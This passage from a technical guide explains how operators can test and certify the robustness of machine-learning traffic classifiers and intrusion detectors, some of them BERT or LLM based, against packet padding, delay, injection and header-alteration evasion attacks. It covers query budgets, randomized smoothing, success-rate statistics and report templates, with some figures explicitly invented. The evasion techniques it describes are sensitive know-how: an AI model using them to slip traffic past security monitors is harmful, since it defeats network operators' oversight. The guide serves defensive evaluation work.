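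The result is described as black-box because the attacker sees only the model's labels. However, the attack program uses reinforcement learning, and its reward formula implies one query for each byte it changes. The training set contains about 48,000 packets, so changing 32 bytes in each would take about 1.5 million queries. Few outsiders could send that many to a commercial product unnoticed. The attacker may not need them, though, because random bytes in the same positions reduced accuracy to 33.28% without any queries. An operator can therefore test for most of this weakness without training anything.

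The attack also needs cooperating software at both ends of the connection. The sender alters each packet and stores the original header values at the end of the packet, and the receiver restores them. A developer who controls both the client and the server could arrange this, but a compromised router alone could not. Jing and colleagues argue that the packets will still arrive because routers forward them by address. That may not hold on every network, since a firewall that tracks TCP connections could drop packets with unexpected sequence numbers. The operator should check whether such packets reach the classifier.

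The result may also reflect the classifier's training more than its resistance to attack. On two of the three datasets, the header changes caused nearly all the loss of accuracy, and inserting bytes before the contents caused almost none. Jing and colleagues do not say whether they kept flows whole when they split the data. If they didn't, the model could have used sequence numbers as a shortcut, as described earlier. The 99.43% would then probably be inflated, and the attack may mostly have removed the shortcut.

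Attacks developed on ET-BERT also transferred unevenly. On the VPN dataset, they reduced a recurrent network's accuracy by 39 percentage points, but a convolutional network's by only 16. The experiments excluded classifiers that use only packet sizes, directions or timings, so the results don't apply to them. Before testing, the operator should ask the vendor whether the product reads packet contents, and if so, which bytes.

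### A safe test of a vendor's product

No operator or vendor appears to have published a robustness assessment of its own deployed traffic classifier. The success rates above come from models that researchers trained themselves, so a buyer has to produce its own evidence.

The operator should first get the vendor's written permission, since the licence may prohibit this kind of testing. It should then set up a replica with the same software version and settings as the live system, on a network that carries no customer traffic. If the product sends data back to the vendor, the operator should turn this off, or altered flows may end up in the training data for the next version.

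Isolation also protects customers from the extra load that altering traffic creates. In a *NetGuise* experiment, traffic that would have exactly filled an emulated 50-megabit link needed 124% of the link's capacity after alteration, and the link dropped 1.84% of the packets. It dropped none when the unaltered traffic would have filled 75% of the link.

Next, the operator replays unaltered flows and checks that the replica gives them the same labels as the live system. Some products may store the label for a server address and reuse it for later flows, which would hide the effect of any alteration. To avoid this, the operator can reset the product between trials or use new addresses for each trial. If it uses new addresses, it must also change the addresses in the unaltered flows, because the change itself could affect the label.

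The operator should set the query limit before the test starts, based on the threat model. Every flow whose label guides the search counts as a query, including any that the tester uses to train a surrogate on the product's labels. The tester should make the final measurement on flows that played no part in the search. For example, with a limit of 100, the tester might use 60 queries to train a surrogate and 40 to refine the attack, then measure success on 500 new flows without changing the attack in response to the results.

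The operator should replay altered and unaltered flows under the same conditions. In *NetGuise*, 200 altered flows went through an emulated network, and 80.1% still received the wrong label the attacker had chosen. Only 3.2% of the unaltered flows received that label, so the network was not causing the errors. The test network varied packet timing by around 2 milliseconds, which reduced the success rate by about 1.5 percentage points for attacks that relied mainly on packet size and by about 3 for those that relied on timing. An operator that tests small delays should therefore replay each flow several times.

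The operator should also record which of the product's outputs changed. NetGuise does not alter the opening message of an encrypted connection, which often reveals what software sent it. A product that compares this message with the packet sizes might detect a mismatch. If the model's label changes but the product's final decision does not, the attack has failed for practical purposes. The operator should still record the changed label, since an update could change how the product combines its evidence.

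Finally, replaying packets does not show that the application still works. The replay program sends recorded packets on schedule, whether or not anything at the other end can use them. The replays in *NetGuise* produced no protocol errors, but they did not run the original applications. The operator should therefore repeat the laboratory check described earlier on a sample of the successful attacks, with the real client and server in the isolated network. If the attack needs a program at the receiving end to remove padding or restore headers, the test should include that program, and the record should state that the attacker must control both ends.

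## Certifying robustness within stated limits

An attack on a flow may exist even when a search finds none. In the earlier three-packet example, PANTS could miss an attack because it tried the features in the wrong order. Certified robustness is a guarantee that no change within a stated limit alters the flow's label.

For a very simple classifier, robustness can be certified by arithmetic, without testing any attacks. In the earlier download example, the classifier with a threshold of 350 bytes changed its label only after 261 dummy packets. Because each dummy packet lowers the mean length further, no attack that adds 260 or fewer can change the label.

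Verification programs can provide similar proofs for neural networks by calculating the range of outputs that a range of inputs can produce. They are slow and work only with certain model designs. In *BARS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested two of the most exact programs on Kitsune, an intrusion detector built from small neural networks. Each took between two and four hours to process 1,000 samples, partly because it had to repeat the calculation for 100 different limits. Neither could handle the sine functions in another classifier, ACID. Wang and colleagues' own method, a form of randomized smoothing, took about 20 seconds for the Kitsune samples and also worked on ACID.

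### How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing needs only the labels a model gives to noisy inputs, so it works with any model design. For each flow, the tester does the following.

1. Make a small number of copies of the model's input, add random noise to each, and see which label the model gives most often.
2. Make a larger number of fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
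3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound on the label's true probability under noise.
4. If the bound is above one half, convert it into a radius. Otherwise abstain, which means certifying nothing for this flow.

Step 2 needs fresh copies because a label that led by luck in step 1 would otherwise keep its lucky votes.

When the noise is normally distributed, with the same spread for every input value, the radius is

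*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*A is the lower bound on the leading label's probability, and *p*B is an upper bound on the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The formula, from a 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues, works because altering a flow shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and only a limited share of the votes can change.

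Testers usually set *p*B to 1 − *p*A, since no other label can have more than the remaining probability. The formula then simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(*p*A).

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which labels each flow by this vote, so an operator that certifies the vote but runs the original model has no guarantee.

### A limit on delay

Suppose a classifier reads 20 gaps between packets. The tester adds noise with σ = 10 milliseconds to each gap and finds *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1. The radius is then 5 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 12.8 milliseconds.

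This is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker delays 20 packets by 2 milliseconds each, every gap grows by 2 milliseconds and the distance is √(20 × 2²), or 8.9 milliseconds. The certificate covers this attack, but not delays of 5 milliseconds each, which give a distance of 22.4 milliseconds. The label might still stay the same under the longer delays, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

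The value of *p*A has to allow for sampling error. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the leading label, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, and the radius falls to about 11 milliseconds. More copies bring the bound closer to the observed share, so the radius depends partly on computing time. For Kitsune on one dataset, Wang and colleagues raised the average radius from 0.26 to 0.42 just by using 10,000 copies instead of 1,000. At 99.9% confidence, up to about one certificate in 1,000 may be wrong.

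Jin and Apostolaki limit the total delay, which is much harder to certify. In a flow that lasts one second, their 20% limit is 200 milliseconds. If the attacker may add all of it to one packet, *R* must be at least 200 milliseconds. If the total delay is at most *D* and the delay per packet is also limited to *c*, the Euclidean distance cannot exceed √(*D* × *c*), so a 10-millisecond limit per packet reduces the necessary radius to about 45 milliseconds.

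Raising σ increases the radius only while the model still recognises the noisy copies. Even if 10,000 copies all got the same label, *R* would be about 3.2σ at 99.9% confidence, so a radius of 200 milliseconds would need a σ of about 63 milliseconds. Noise of that size would mask the difference between gaps of 20 and 30 milliseconds, and a model that relies on such differences would mislabel a lot of ordinary traffic.

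An inserted packet falls outside this kind of limit. Suppose a classifier reads the first three gaps of a flow, which are 10, 30 and 20 milliseconds, and an attacker inserts a packet halfway through the first gap. The classifier now reads 5, 5 and 30. The attacker has not delayed any packets, but the distance between the two inputs is about 27 milliseconds because the later gaps have shifted by one position.

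### Fitting the noise to each feature

A single noise level σ makes sense when every input is a gap in milliseconds. Summary features have different units and ranges. Even after they are put on a common scale, a tiny change in one may alter the model's output while a large change in another does not. With equal noise on all of them, the most sensitive feature limits the certified radius for the rest.

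BARS chooses a different amount of noise for each feature. It first adjusts the relative amounts until many noisy copies lie close to the model's decision boundary, then scales all the noise up or down to get the largest average radius. The certified region extends further along features the model is less sensitive to. The BARS-L version only stretches the normal distribution, while BARS-G can also change its shape.

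Wang and colleagues tested both on three systems. Kitsune learns from harmless traffic and raises an alarm when new traffic looks different, CADE detects traffic unlike any class it has learned, and ACID sorts attacks by type. On traffic from a network that the Mirai botnet attacked, Kitsune's average radius was 0.20 with ordinary smoothing, 0.34 with BARS-L and 0.42 with BARS-G. For ACID's harmless flows, the averages were 0.31, 0.40 and 0.48. On one graphics processor, BARS-G took about 20 milliseconds per sample for Kitsune and 3.5 for ACID.

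Training with noise doesn't have to make a classifier worse on ordinary traffic. When Wang and colleagues retrained CADE on noisy copies from BARS-G, its false alarms fell from 3.5% to 1.9%, and it missed no more unfamiliar traffic than before.

The radii can also help an operator choose between designs. Versions of Kitsune with 2 and 32 component networks had almost the same detection F1 score, about 0.98, but their average radii were 4.55 and 0.46, respectively.

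A larger radius does not always indicate a larger region, because BARS calculates a flow's radius as the mean of the largest permitted change in each feature. With two features, a circle of radius 4 has a mean of 4 and an area of about 50. An ellipse that extends 1 unit along the first feature and 9 along the second has a mean of 5 but an area of only about 28. If an attacker changes only the first feature, by 2 units, the flow stays inside the circle but leaves the ellipse, so the classifier with the higher mean gives no guarantee against that change.

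BARS-G's guarantee also depends on smoothing the altered flow with noise adjusted to the attacker's changes, which the operator of a live system doesn't know. BARS-L uses the same noise before and after the attack, so its guarantee is easier to apply. But BARS fits separate noise to each traffic class, so the operator would still have to make sure an altered flow gets the same noise as the original.

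The certificates for Kitsune cover only traffic that it classifies as harmless, and show how much that traffic can vary without setting off a false alarm. An operator worried about evasion needs the opposite guarantee, that malicious traffic will still set off an alarm after an attacker alters it. The ACID results are more relevant to evasion because they include attack classes.

### Restricting noise to what an attacker controls

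*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) adds noise only to the features that Li's paper on attacks classifies as directly controllable, such as the number of packets sent and their header flags. The classifiers are again large language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B.

Models perform badly on noisy values if they weren't trained on them, so Li first fine-tunes each model on every training flow plus two noisy copies of it. The table gives the results for σ = 0.25, with LLaMA3 first and Qwen3 second. Certified accuracy is the share of flows that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a radius at least as large as the stated limit. Here the radius must cover an attacker who changes every directly controllable feature by up to 0.05 on a normalised scale.

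| Dataset | Features with noise | Smoothed classifier correct | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | 82% / 79% | 69% / 55% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 88% / 100% | 65% / 100% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 36% / 42% | 3% / 4% |

On CIC-IDS-2018, the models were about 84% accurate before the noise training, so smoothing lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points. The method failed almost completely on RT-IoT2022, where certified accuracy was at most 10% even at a radius of 0.05, a much easier target. Training on four noisy copies per flow instead of two raised it to 76% and 69%.

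Most of the gain from restricting noise to the controllable features came from using the same kind of noise in training and certification. At a radius of 0.05, LLaMA3's certified accuracy on CIC-IDS-2018 was 76% with restricted noise and 4% with noise on every feature, but the model had trained only on restricted noise. When Li trained another model with noise on every feature, the advantage shrank to between 4 and 19 points. Noise on a random selection of features did about as well as noise on the controllable ones, to within 2 points on average.

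The certificates don't cover some changes that are easy to make. Flipping one header flag moves a feature by 1 on the normalised scale. With 200 noisy copies and σ = 0.25, the radius can't exceed about 0.46 even if every copy gets the same label, so none of the certificates in the table covers even one flipped flag. For CIC-IDS-2018, the certificates also exclude gap statistics for the whole flow. Extra packets change those statistics, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a flow with extra packets.

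Certification is also too slow for a router that has to choose a path while the flow is still running. Certifying the 120 to 168 test flows of one dataset at three noise levels took one or two hours on a graphics processor with 97 gigabytes of memory, or roughly 7 to 20 seconds per flow at each noise level.

### From feature limits to packet limits

Jin and Apostolaki argue for searching for packets and not just feature values, and their argument is also an objection to certificates for feature values. An attacker's limits are measured in milliseconds, bytes and packets, but the certificate's radius is a distance between features, so the operator can't tell from the radius alone whether the certificate covers what the attacker can do.

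For a short flow, the operator can calculate by hand how far an attacker can move the classifier's input. In the earlier example with gaps of 10, 30 and 20 milliseconds, the attacker could add 12 milliseconds of delay, divided between packets 1 and 3. This can raise the mean gap by at most 4 milliseconds and the longest gap by at most 2. If the classifier reads only those two features, no permitted change moves its input by more than √(4² + 2²), or about 4.5 milliseconds. A feature-level certificate with a larger radius therefore covers every change this attacker can make. For a long flow with dozens of features, a solver would have to find the largest possible distance, and that distance might be too large to certify.

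Certificates are also looser than attack tests, because they have to cover every change within the radius, including changes the attacker can't make. An attacker who can only add delay can't shorten the gaps between packets, but half of the possible changes to each gap do. With 20 gaps, only about one-millionth of the certified region shortens none of them. If a combination of changes that the attacker can't make alters the label, the certified radius still has to be smaller than that combination. The formula also assumes the least robust model that could have produced the same votes, and the real model may be much more robust.

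Certifying against inserted packets requires a different kind of noise. In a simple scheme, the tester makes each copy by randomly dropping each packet with 90% probability. An inserted packet is then missing from 90% of the copies, and the classifier labels those copies as it would have without the attack. A label that had 70% of the votes keeps at least 63%. After three insertions it still has at least 51%, but after a fourth it could lose its majority. To certify against the 20 packets that Jin and Apostolaki let an end-host attacker inject, the tester would have to drop more than 96.6% of packets, even if the original vote were unanimous. Each copy of a 30-packet flow would then keep about one packet, and few classifiers could label traffic accurately from so little data.

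Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) present *CertTA*, which they call the first method to certify several kinds of change together. It covers padding and delay, which add to existing values, and discrete changes such as inserting dummy packets. CertTA applies all of these changes to the noisy copies and derives the certified region from the labels the model gives those copies.

Yan and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, CICDOH20 and TIISSRC23, with six models that variously take summary statistics, packet sequences or raw bytes as input. They report much stronger guarantees than those from ordinary smoothing, BARS or RS-Del, with "very minimal" losses on clean traffic. Operators can use the published code to check both claims for one dataset and one model in about six hours of computing and four hours of staff time. Repeating every experiment might take several weeks.

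CertTA answers the first objection fairly well, because it covers the three kinds of change that Jin and Apostolaki allow their end-host attacker. The operator still has to check that the certified region contains the whole perturbation budget, including the case where the attacker delays, pads and injects as much as possible in the same flow. For example, a certificate for 5 dummy packets doesn't cover an attacker who can inject 20. The second objection remains, because CertTA still has to protect against the worst case within its region. Its tests included BAP and Amoeba but not PANTS, which had a higher median success rate than either in Jin and Apostolaki's tests.

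Yan and colleagues also combine CertTA with an anomaly detector, a model that flags unusual traffic. An attacker's changes are likely to stay within the certified limits if they are small, and risk detection if they are large. This combination may work well in practice, but detection is not guaranteed, so the operator should test the detector like any other classifier.

### Scores that only estimate a limit

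Some robustness scores resemble certified radii but guarantee nothing. CLEVER, for example, estimates the smallest change that would make a model mislabel an input. It samples the model's slopes at random nearby points, uses the steepest ones to estimate the maximum slope, and calculates how far the input would have to move at that slope to change the label.

If the correct label leads by 0.6 and the estimated maximum slope is 0.05 per millisecond, the score is 12 milliseconds. But if the samples missed a small region where the slope is 0.2 per millisecond, a change of 3 milliseconds might be enough to change the label. More samples make such a mistake less likely, but they don't produce a bound with a known chance of error, as the vote count in randomized smoothing does.

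*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) lists CLEVER among its "certified robustness metrics", but also correctly describes it as an estimate. On ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of about 1.2 million flows, CLEVER scores were below 1.5 for scans for weak points in a network and above 8.0 for password-guessing attacks. The difference is a good reason to test the scans first, but it does not prove that every change smaller than 8.0 leaves a password-guessing attack's label unchanged.

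The attacks also alter feature values directly, and the features include the flow's identifier and timestamp. The random forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to about 27% at the smallest budget, but an unknown part of that drop may come from changes that no attacker could make, or from shortcuts in the model.

### Using a certificate and an attack test together

Robust accuracy is the share of flows that a classifier labels correctly both before and after the best possible attack. A certificate can underestimate it by failing to certify some safe flows, and an attack test can overestimate it by failing to find some vulnerable ones. The true value therefore lies between the two results if both methods use the same classifier, flows and limits.

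Here are invented results for 1,000 flows.

| Result | Flows |
|---|---|
| Mislabelled without any attack | 100 |
| Correctly labelled and certified | 550 |
| Correctly labelled, but the search found a valid attack | 200 |
| Correctly labelled, with neither a certificate nor an attack | 150 |

The 550 certified flows count as robust, apart from the small chance of error in each certificate, so robust accuracy is at least 55%. The 100 mislabelled flows and the 200 with a known attack do not count, so robust accuracy is at most 70%. The robustness of the other 150 flows is unknown. The tester may be able to certify some of them by making more noisy copies, or find attacks on others by searching for longer.

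The certified region must include everything the attack test permits. If the certificate covers up to 10 milliseconds of total delay and the attack search may add up to 50, the certified figure of 55% does not apply to the attacker in the test. The tester should repeat the search with the 10-millisecond limit and report the 50-millisecond result separately, as an upper limit without a matching lower limit.

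Both tests also have to use the smoothed classifier. If each vote takes 1,000 noisy copies, PANTS must run the model 1,000 times to check each label, so a search that takes an hour on the original model could take weeks. The tester can shorten the search by using fewer copies and repeating the full vote only for flows that appear to succeed.

At 99.9% confidence, valid attacks should succeed against at most about one certified flow in 1,000. If they succeed more often, there is probably an error in the certification code, the check on the attacker's limits or the feature extraction, and the tester should find it before trusting either the certificates or the attack results.

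## Calculating and reporting the results

A test produces a list of flows, each with its true label and the labels the classifier gave it before and after each attack. Two honest testers can calculate success rates from this list that differ by ten percentage points if they divide by different totals or differ in how they treat flows the classifier had already mislabeled before the attack. A report therefore has to state which total the tester used and how the tester treated those flows.

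### One test, several success rates

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 900 of 1,000 test flows. Attack A misleads it on 315 of those 900 and attack B on 270. Both attacks succeed on 185 of those flows, so at least one succeeds on 400.

Let *N* be the number of test flows and *C* the number that the classifier labels correctly before any attack. Let *S* be the number of those *C* flows on which at least one valid attack succeeds. Then

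attack success rate among all flows = *S* / *N* = 400 / 1,000 = 40.0%

attack success rate among correctly labelled flows = *S* / *C* = 400 / 900 = 44.4%

robust accuracy = (*C* − *S*) / *N* = 500 / 1,000 = 50.0%

The 400 is the number of flows on which at least one attack worked. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends this per-flow count over reporting only the most successful attack. An attacker who can run both attacks can use whichever works on a given flow, so the robust accuracy of 58.5% under attack A alone is too high. Averaging the two success rates overstates robustness even more, and adding 315 to 270 double-counts the 185 flows on which both attacks worked.

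Most disagreements concern the 100 flows that the classifier mislabels without any attack. A tester who counts them as successful attacks gets 500 out of 1,000, or 50.0%. This correctly measures how many flows end up with the wrong label, but it includes errors that the attacker didn't cause.

Jin and Apostolaki define success in two ways. Their formal definition requires the label after the attack to differ from the classifier's original label, but when PANTS checks a finished flow, it compares the new label with the true one. In the example, the two definitions agree on the 900 correctly labelled flows but can disagree on the 100 mislabelled ones. An attack that leaves a wrong label unchanged succeeds only under the true-label definition, and one that accidentally corrects a wrong label succeeds only under the original-label definition. The success rate under the original-label definition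 could be anywhere from 40.0% to 50.0%, depending on how many of the 100 labels change.

Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the model must label the original input correctly. The clearest choice for an operator is to calculate the success rate by attacking only correctly labelled flows, and to report *N*, *C* and *S* so that readers can work out the other versions of the rate.

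The numerator should count original flows, not altered ones. PANTS generates about 1 to 180 altered versions of each flow when it produces training data for hardening, so dividing altered flows by original flows could give a rate far above 100%.

Even a carefully defined success rate can mislead an operator comparing two classifiers. Suppose a second classifier labels only 600 of the same 1,000 flows correctly, and the attacks cause it to mislabel 240 of those. Its success rates are 24.0% of all flows and 40.0% of correctly labelled flows, both better than the first classifier's. But it labels only 360 flows correctly under attack, compared with 500 for the first. A success rate should therefore always be reported with clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Alatwi (2024), in *Evaluation and Detection of Adversarial Attacks in ML-based NIDS*, says the lack of standard metrics makes it harder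 to compare how well intrusion detectors resist attack.

### How certain the figures are

Another sample of 900 flows would give a slightly different success rate. If *p* is the measured rate and *n* the number of flows, an approximate 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 400 successes among 900 flows, the formula gives an interval of 41.2% to 47.7%. It fails when successes are very rare. If an attack succeeds on none of 60 flows, the interval has zero width, although a true rate of up to about 5% is also consistent with that result. When there are no successes, 3/*n* is a reasonable upper limit.

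The formula also assumes that the flows are independent, but flows from the same session are not. They share an application version, a server and a home connection, so an attack that works on one will often work on the rest. Suppose the 900 flows come from 180 sessions of five flows each. If the attack always succeeded or failed on all five flows in a session, the test would contain only 180 independent results, and the interval would widen to 37.2%–51.7%.

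Real sessions usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians measure the similarity of flows within a session by a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the flows are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With *m* flows per session, *n* flows carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5 in this example, the 900 flows are equivalent to about 300 independent ones, and the interval is 38.8% to 50.1%.

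When sessions differ in length, resampling is easier. The tester draws 180 sessions at random from the original 180, allowing repeats, and recalculates the success rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated rates gives the 95% confidence interval. If some customers contributed many sessions, the tester should resample customers instead of individual sessions.

Repeating the search on the same flows measures how much the result depends on random starting points and solver timeouts. Suppose five runs succeed on 392, 398, 400, 403 and 407 of the 900 flows. Their standard deviation is about 0.6 percentage points. Treating the runs as 4,500 separate flows would give a confidence interval of 43.0% to 45.9%, which is too narrow because the test contains only 900 flows. The report should give the confidence interval and the spread between runs separately. A tester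 may also count a flow as vulnerable if any run succeeded, which is closer to what a persistent attacker could do, but should then say that the figure combines five runs.

### Which flows the attacker can move, and where

An overall rate counts all wrong labels equally, but on the gaming route the operator mainly wants to know which kinds of traffic an attacker can pass off as gaming. The next table divides the same invented test set by true class. The "gaming" columns come from a separate search aimed at that label, because a search that accepts any wrong label may stop before it reaches "gaming".

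| True class | Flows | Correct before and after attack | Labelled "gaming" before attack | Labelled "gaming" after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 300 | 120 (40%) | 3 | 63 (21%) |
| Video streaming | 200 | 90 (45%) | 3 | 51 (25.5%) |
| File transfer | 200 | 110 (55%) | 2 | 12 (6%) |
| Backup | 100 | 60 (60%) | 0 | 0 |
| Gaming | 200 | 120 (60%) | 180 | not applicable |

Web browsing has the lowest robust accuracy, but video streaming is the easiest class to disguise as gaming. Backups are fairly hard to disguise this way, although with only 100 flows the true success rate could still be about 3%. Overall, the share of non-gaming flows that the operator sends over the fast route rises from 1.0% (8 of 800) to 15.8% (126 of 800).

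This last measure uses all 800 non-gaming flows, including those the classifier mislabelled before the attack. A backup mislabelled as web browsing still takes the ordinary route, so its sender could gain from an attack. Counting only correctly labelled flows is useful for judging the model, but the operator's costs depend on the route each flow takes.

They also depend on the volume of traffic. Suppose streaming accounts for 60% of non-gaming bytes, web browsing for 20%, file transfers for 15% and backups for 5%. Weighting each class's rate by its share gives

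0.60 × 25.5% + 0.20 × 21% + 0.15 × 6% + 0.05 × 0% = 20.4%

of bytes, which is noticeably higher than the 15.8% of flows. This assumes that large and small flows within a class are equally easy to disguise. If the tester knows the size of each flow, it is better to add up the bytes directly.

Weights for harm are more subjective. If 40 successful attacks on an intrusion detector each do 1 unit of harm and 2 others each do 50, those 2 account for most of the total. A harm-weighted score can help an operator decide what to fix first, but it depends heavily on the estimate of 50 units, so the report should show the unweighted counts and the harm estimates next to the score.

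### Results at several budgets

A result for a single perturbation budget gives little information about how a classifier performs against slightly weaker or stronger attackers. The invented figures below show robust accuracy for two classifiers as the limit on added delay grows.

| Permitted delay, as a share of flow duration | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90% | 86% | 75% | 50% | 20% |
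| Classifier B | 85% | 78% | 72% | 65% | 55% |

A is clearly better at a budget of 5%, and B is at 20%. An operator that considers delays above 10% unlikely, because users would complain, might reasonably choose A. Robust accuracy at a budget of 0% must equal clean accuracy, which gives a simple check on the calculation.

If attackers can also pad and inject packets, the tester can draw one curve for each type of change, with the others held fixed, and another in which all the limits increase together. The separate curves help engineers find the cause of a weakness, but the combined curve matters more for the decision because attackers can make all these changes at once.

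The tester can also present the same information by finding the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds on each flow and reporting the median. Repeatedly halving the range from 0% to 40% delay locates this budget to within 1.25 percentage points in five searches per flow, assuming that each search finds an attack if one exists. For some flows, no search will succeed even at 40%. The report should list these as "above 40%", because omitting them would make the classifier look weaker than it is.

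### Checking that a low success rate is not a weak test

A low attack success rate can result from a robust classifier or a broken attack tool, and random testing can't reliably distinguish the two. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. They wrote their guidance mostly for image classifiers, but it includes checks that can be adapted to traffic classifiers.

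| Check | Expected result | Likely problem otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Double the search steps or the time limit | Success does not fall, and barely rises | A fall suggests a programming error, and a large rise means the search stopped too early |
| Raise the attacker's limits | Success does not fall | The search gets lost in the larger range of options |
| Compare attacks flow by flow | The fully informed attack finds nearly everything that less informed ones find | The model's gradients point the search in the wrong direction |
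| Try thousands of random changes per flow | They reveal few or no attacks that the search missed | The search overlooks part of the permitted range |
| Attack a model that is known to be weak | Success is high | The tool is faulty or has unsuitable settings |

An attack that respects a 10% delay limit also respects a 20% limit, so every flow that is vulnerable at 10% is vulnerable at 20%. When drawing the final curve, the tester should therefore count a flow that was successfully attacked at one limit as vulnerable at all larger limits. The tester should also keep the raw results in the record, because a raw success rate that falls as the limit increases shows that the attack search needs work.

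In one of the original checks, Carlini and colleagues expect an attack with no limits to succeed on every input, since an attacker could replace one image with another. For traffic, this check applies only when the attacker can control enough of the model's input to imitate another class. For example, a compromised router that can only delay packets should have a success rate of 0% against a classifier that uses only packet lengths.

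*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more demanding test, which plants a weakness in a model and checks whether the attack finds it. For each test input, the last layer of a neural network is replaced with one trained to separate slightly altered copies of the input from copies altered by the full permitted amount. This guarantees that the new model changes its label somewhere within the limits, so a good attack should succeed. The test also tries a similar number of random changes. If those succeed just as often, the planted weakness was too easy to find for the test to show much about the attack.

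The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that stronger attacks broke the other two. The result shows that peer review often misses weak evaluations, but not how common they are, because the 13 defences were not a random sample.

The tester has to plant a weakness that a valid flow can trigger. The tester could build the model from the earlier three-packet example, where PANTS missed the weakness because it requested the mean gap before requesting the longest gap. If PANTS fails on this model, the tester will know that its search order can make it miss attacks. A random forest has no last layer to replace, so the tester would have to train a small forest on the two groups of copies instead.

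If the product combines a classifier with an anomaly detector, the attack has to mislead both. Zimmermann and colleagues test for this by running the attack twice, first to find inputs that change the label without triggering the detector, and then to find inputs that change the label and do trigger it. An attack that doesn't account for the detector may pass one of these tests by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

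Counting timeouts separately gives a range for robust accuracy. Suppose the classifier labels 900 of 1,000 flows correctly, and among those 900 the search succeeds on 400, finishes without success on 380 and runs out of time on 120. Robust accuracy is 50.0% if all 120 flows are safe and 38.0% if none are, so the report should give the number of timeouts next to the 50.0% figure.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) blame unreliable robustness claims on mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks implementations of gradient-based attacks under the same conditions. It can help a tester choose an implementation of PGD, but not of the solver in PANTS. The report should name the exact version of each tool, because two implementations of the same attack may not perform equally well.

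A test can pass all these checks and still be weak. Carlini and colleagues warn that completely ineffective defences could satisfy their whole checklist, and that following it without thought may do more harm than good.

### A one-page report

The template below collects the results for the gaming route. **All figures and dates in the example column are invented.** The end-host results come from the 1,000-flow example.

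| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier version | Model, feature code, settings and a digital fingerprint of the files | Path classifier 3.2, random forest with 22 summary features |
| Data | Source, dates, classes, number of flows and sessions, separation from training data | 1,000 flows from 200 sessions, recorded 1–14 September 2026, after training ended |
| Threat models | Goal, position, knowledge and direction of changes | Developer and compromised router, each seeking the label "gaming", client-to-server packets only |
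| Constraints | Perturbation budget and limits that keep the application working | Developer (20, 20, 20, 0), router (20, 0, 0, 0), at most 50 ms of delay per packet |
| Tools and compute | Versions, settings, time limits, runs and hardware | PANTS and one learned policy, 60-second solver limit, five runs, 31 hours on a 20-core server |
| Clean results | Accuracy and the errors that matter | 90.0% accuracy, 1.0% of non-gaming flows labelled "gaming" |
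| Robust results, any wrong label | Numerator, denominator and interval | Fully informed developer: 400 of 900 misled, robust accuracy 50.0% (44.6–55.4%). Fully informed router: 180 of 900 misled, robust accuracy 72.0% |
| Robust results, harmful label | Share of non-gaming flows labelled "gaming" | Developer: 3.3% blind, 6.0% with 100 queries, 15.8% fully informed (11.4–20.1%). Router: 1.5% blind, 5.0% fully informed |
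| Failures and timeouts | Unfinished searches and attacks that failed in the laboratory | 120 timeouts in the developer test. 4 of 50 sampled attacks broke the application, and the results above are not corrected for this |
| Untested attackers | Powers and positions outside the test | Changes in both directions, early packet injection, poisoned training data |
| Operational consequence | Effect on customers, capacity or security | Up to 20.4% of non-gaming bytes could take the fast route. It has room for 10% |
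| Decision | Pass mark, action and person responsible | Fails the 10% mark. Cap each customer's fast-route traffic, and do not extend the policy to more sites. Head of routing |
| Retest date | Date and events that bring it forward | 15 January 2027, or before any change to the model or the routing policy |

The pass mark in the example comes from the fast route's spare capacity. If non-gaming traffic totals 10 gigabits per second and the fast route has 1 gigabit per second to spare, the route can absorb 10% of that traffic before games suffer. The fully informed developer's result of 20.4% assumes that every sender uses the attack, so about half of them would be enough to fill the spare capacity. An operator that considers such wide use far-fetched could set a higher mark, but should do so before the test and record the reason.

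The "untested attackers" row is easy to leave out and often contains the main risk. In the example, a developer who runs her own server could change packets in both directions, and the test did not measure how often she would succeed. "Untested" is a more accurate entry than "low risk" unless the operator has separate evidence.

### Different readers and what to withhold

Executives need to know the operational consequence, the decision and roughly how reliable the evidence is. A summary for them could read: "Developers with full knowledge of our model could put enough extra traffic on the gaming route to slow down games. With 100 trial flows and no copy of the model, they would succeed much less often. Until we fix this, we will cap each customer's use of the route." This is more useful to them than "Robust accuracy is 50.0%". The summary should not omit the intervals or the untested attackers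 just because they complicate the message.

Engineers need data on individual flows to reproduce errors and find out whether a few features cause most of them. For each flow, the test record should contain the original and altered packets, both labels, the model's scores, the random seed, and whether the search succeeded, failed or timed out.

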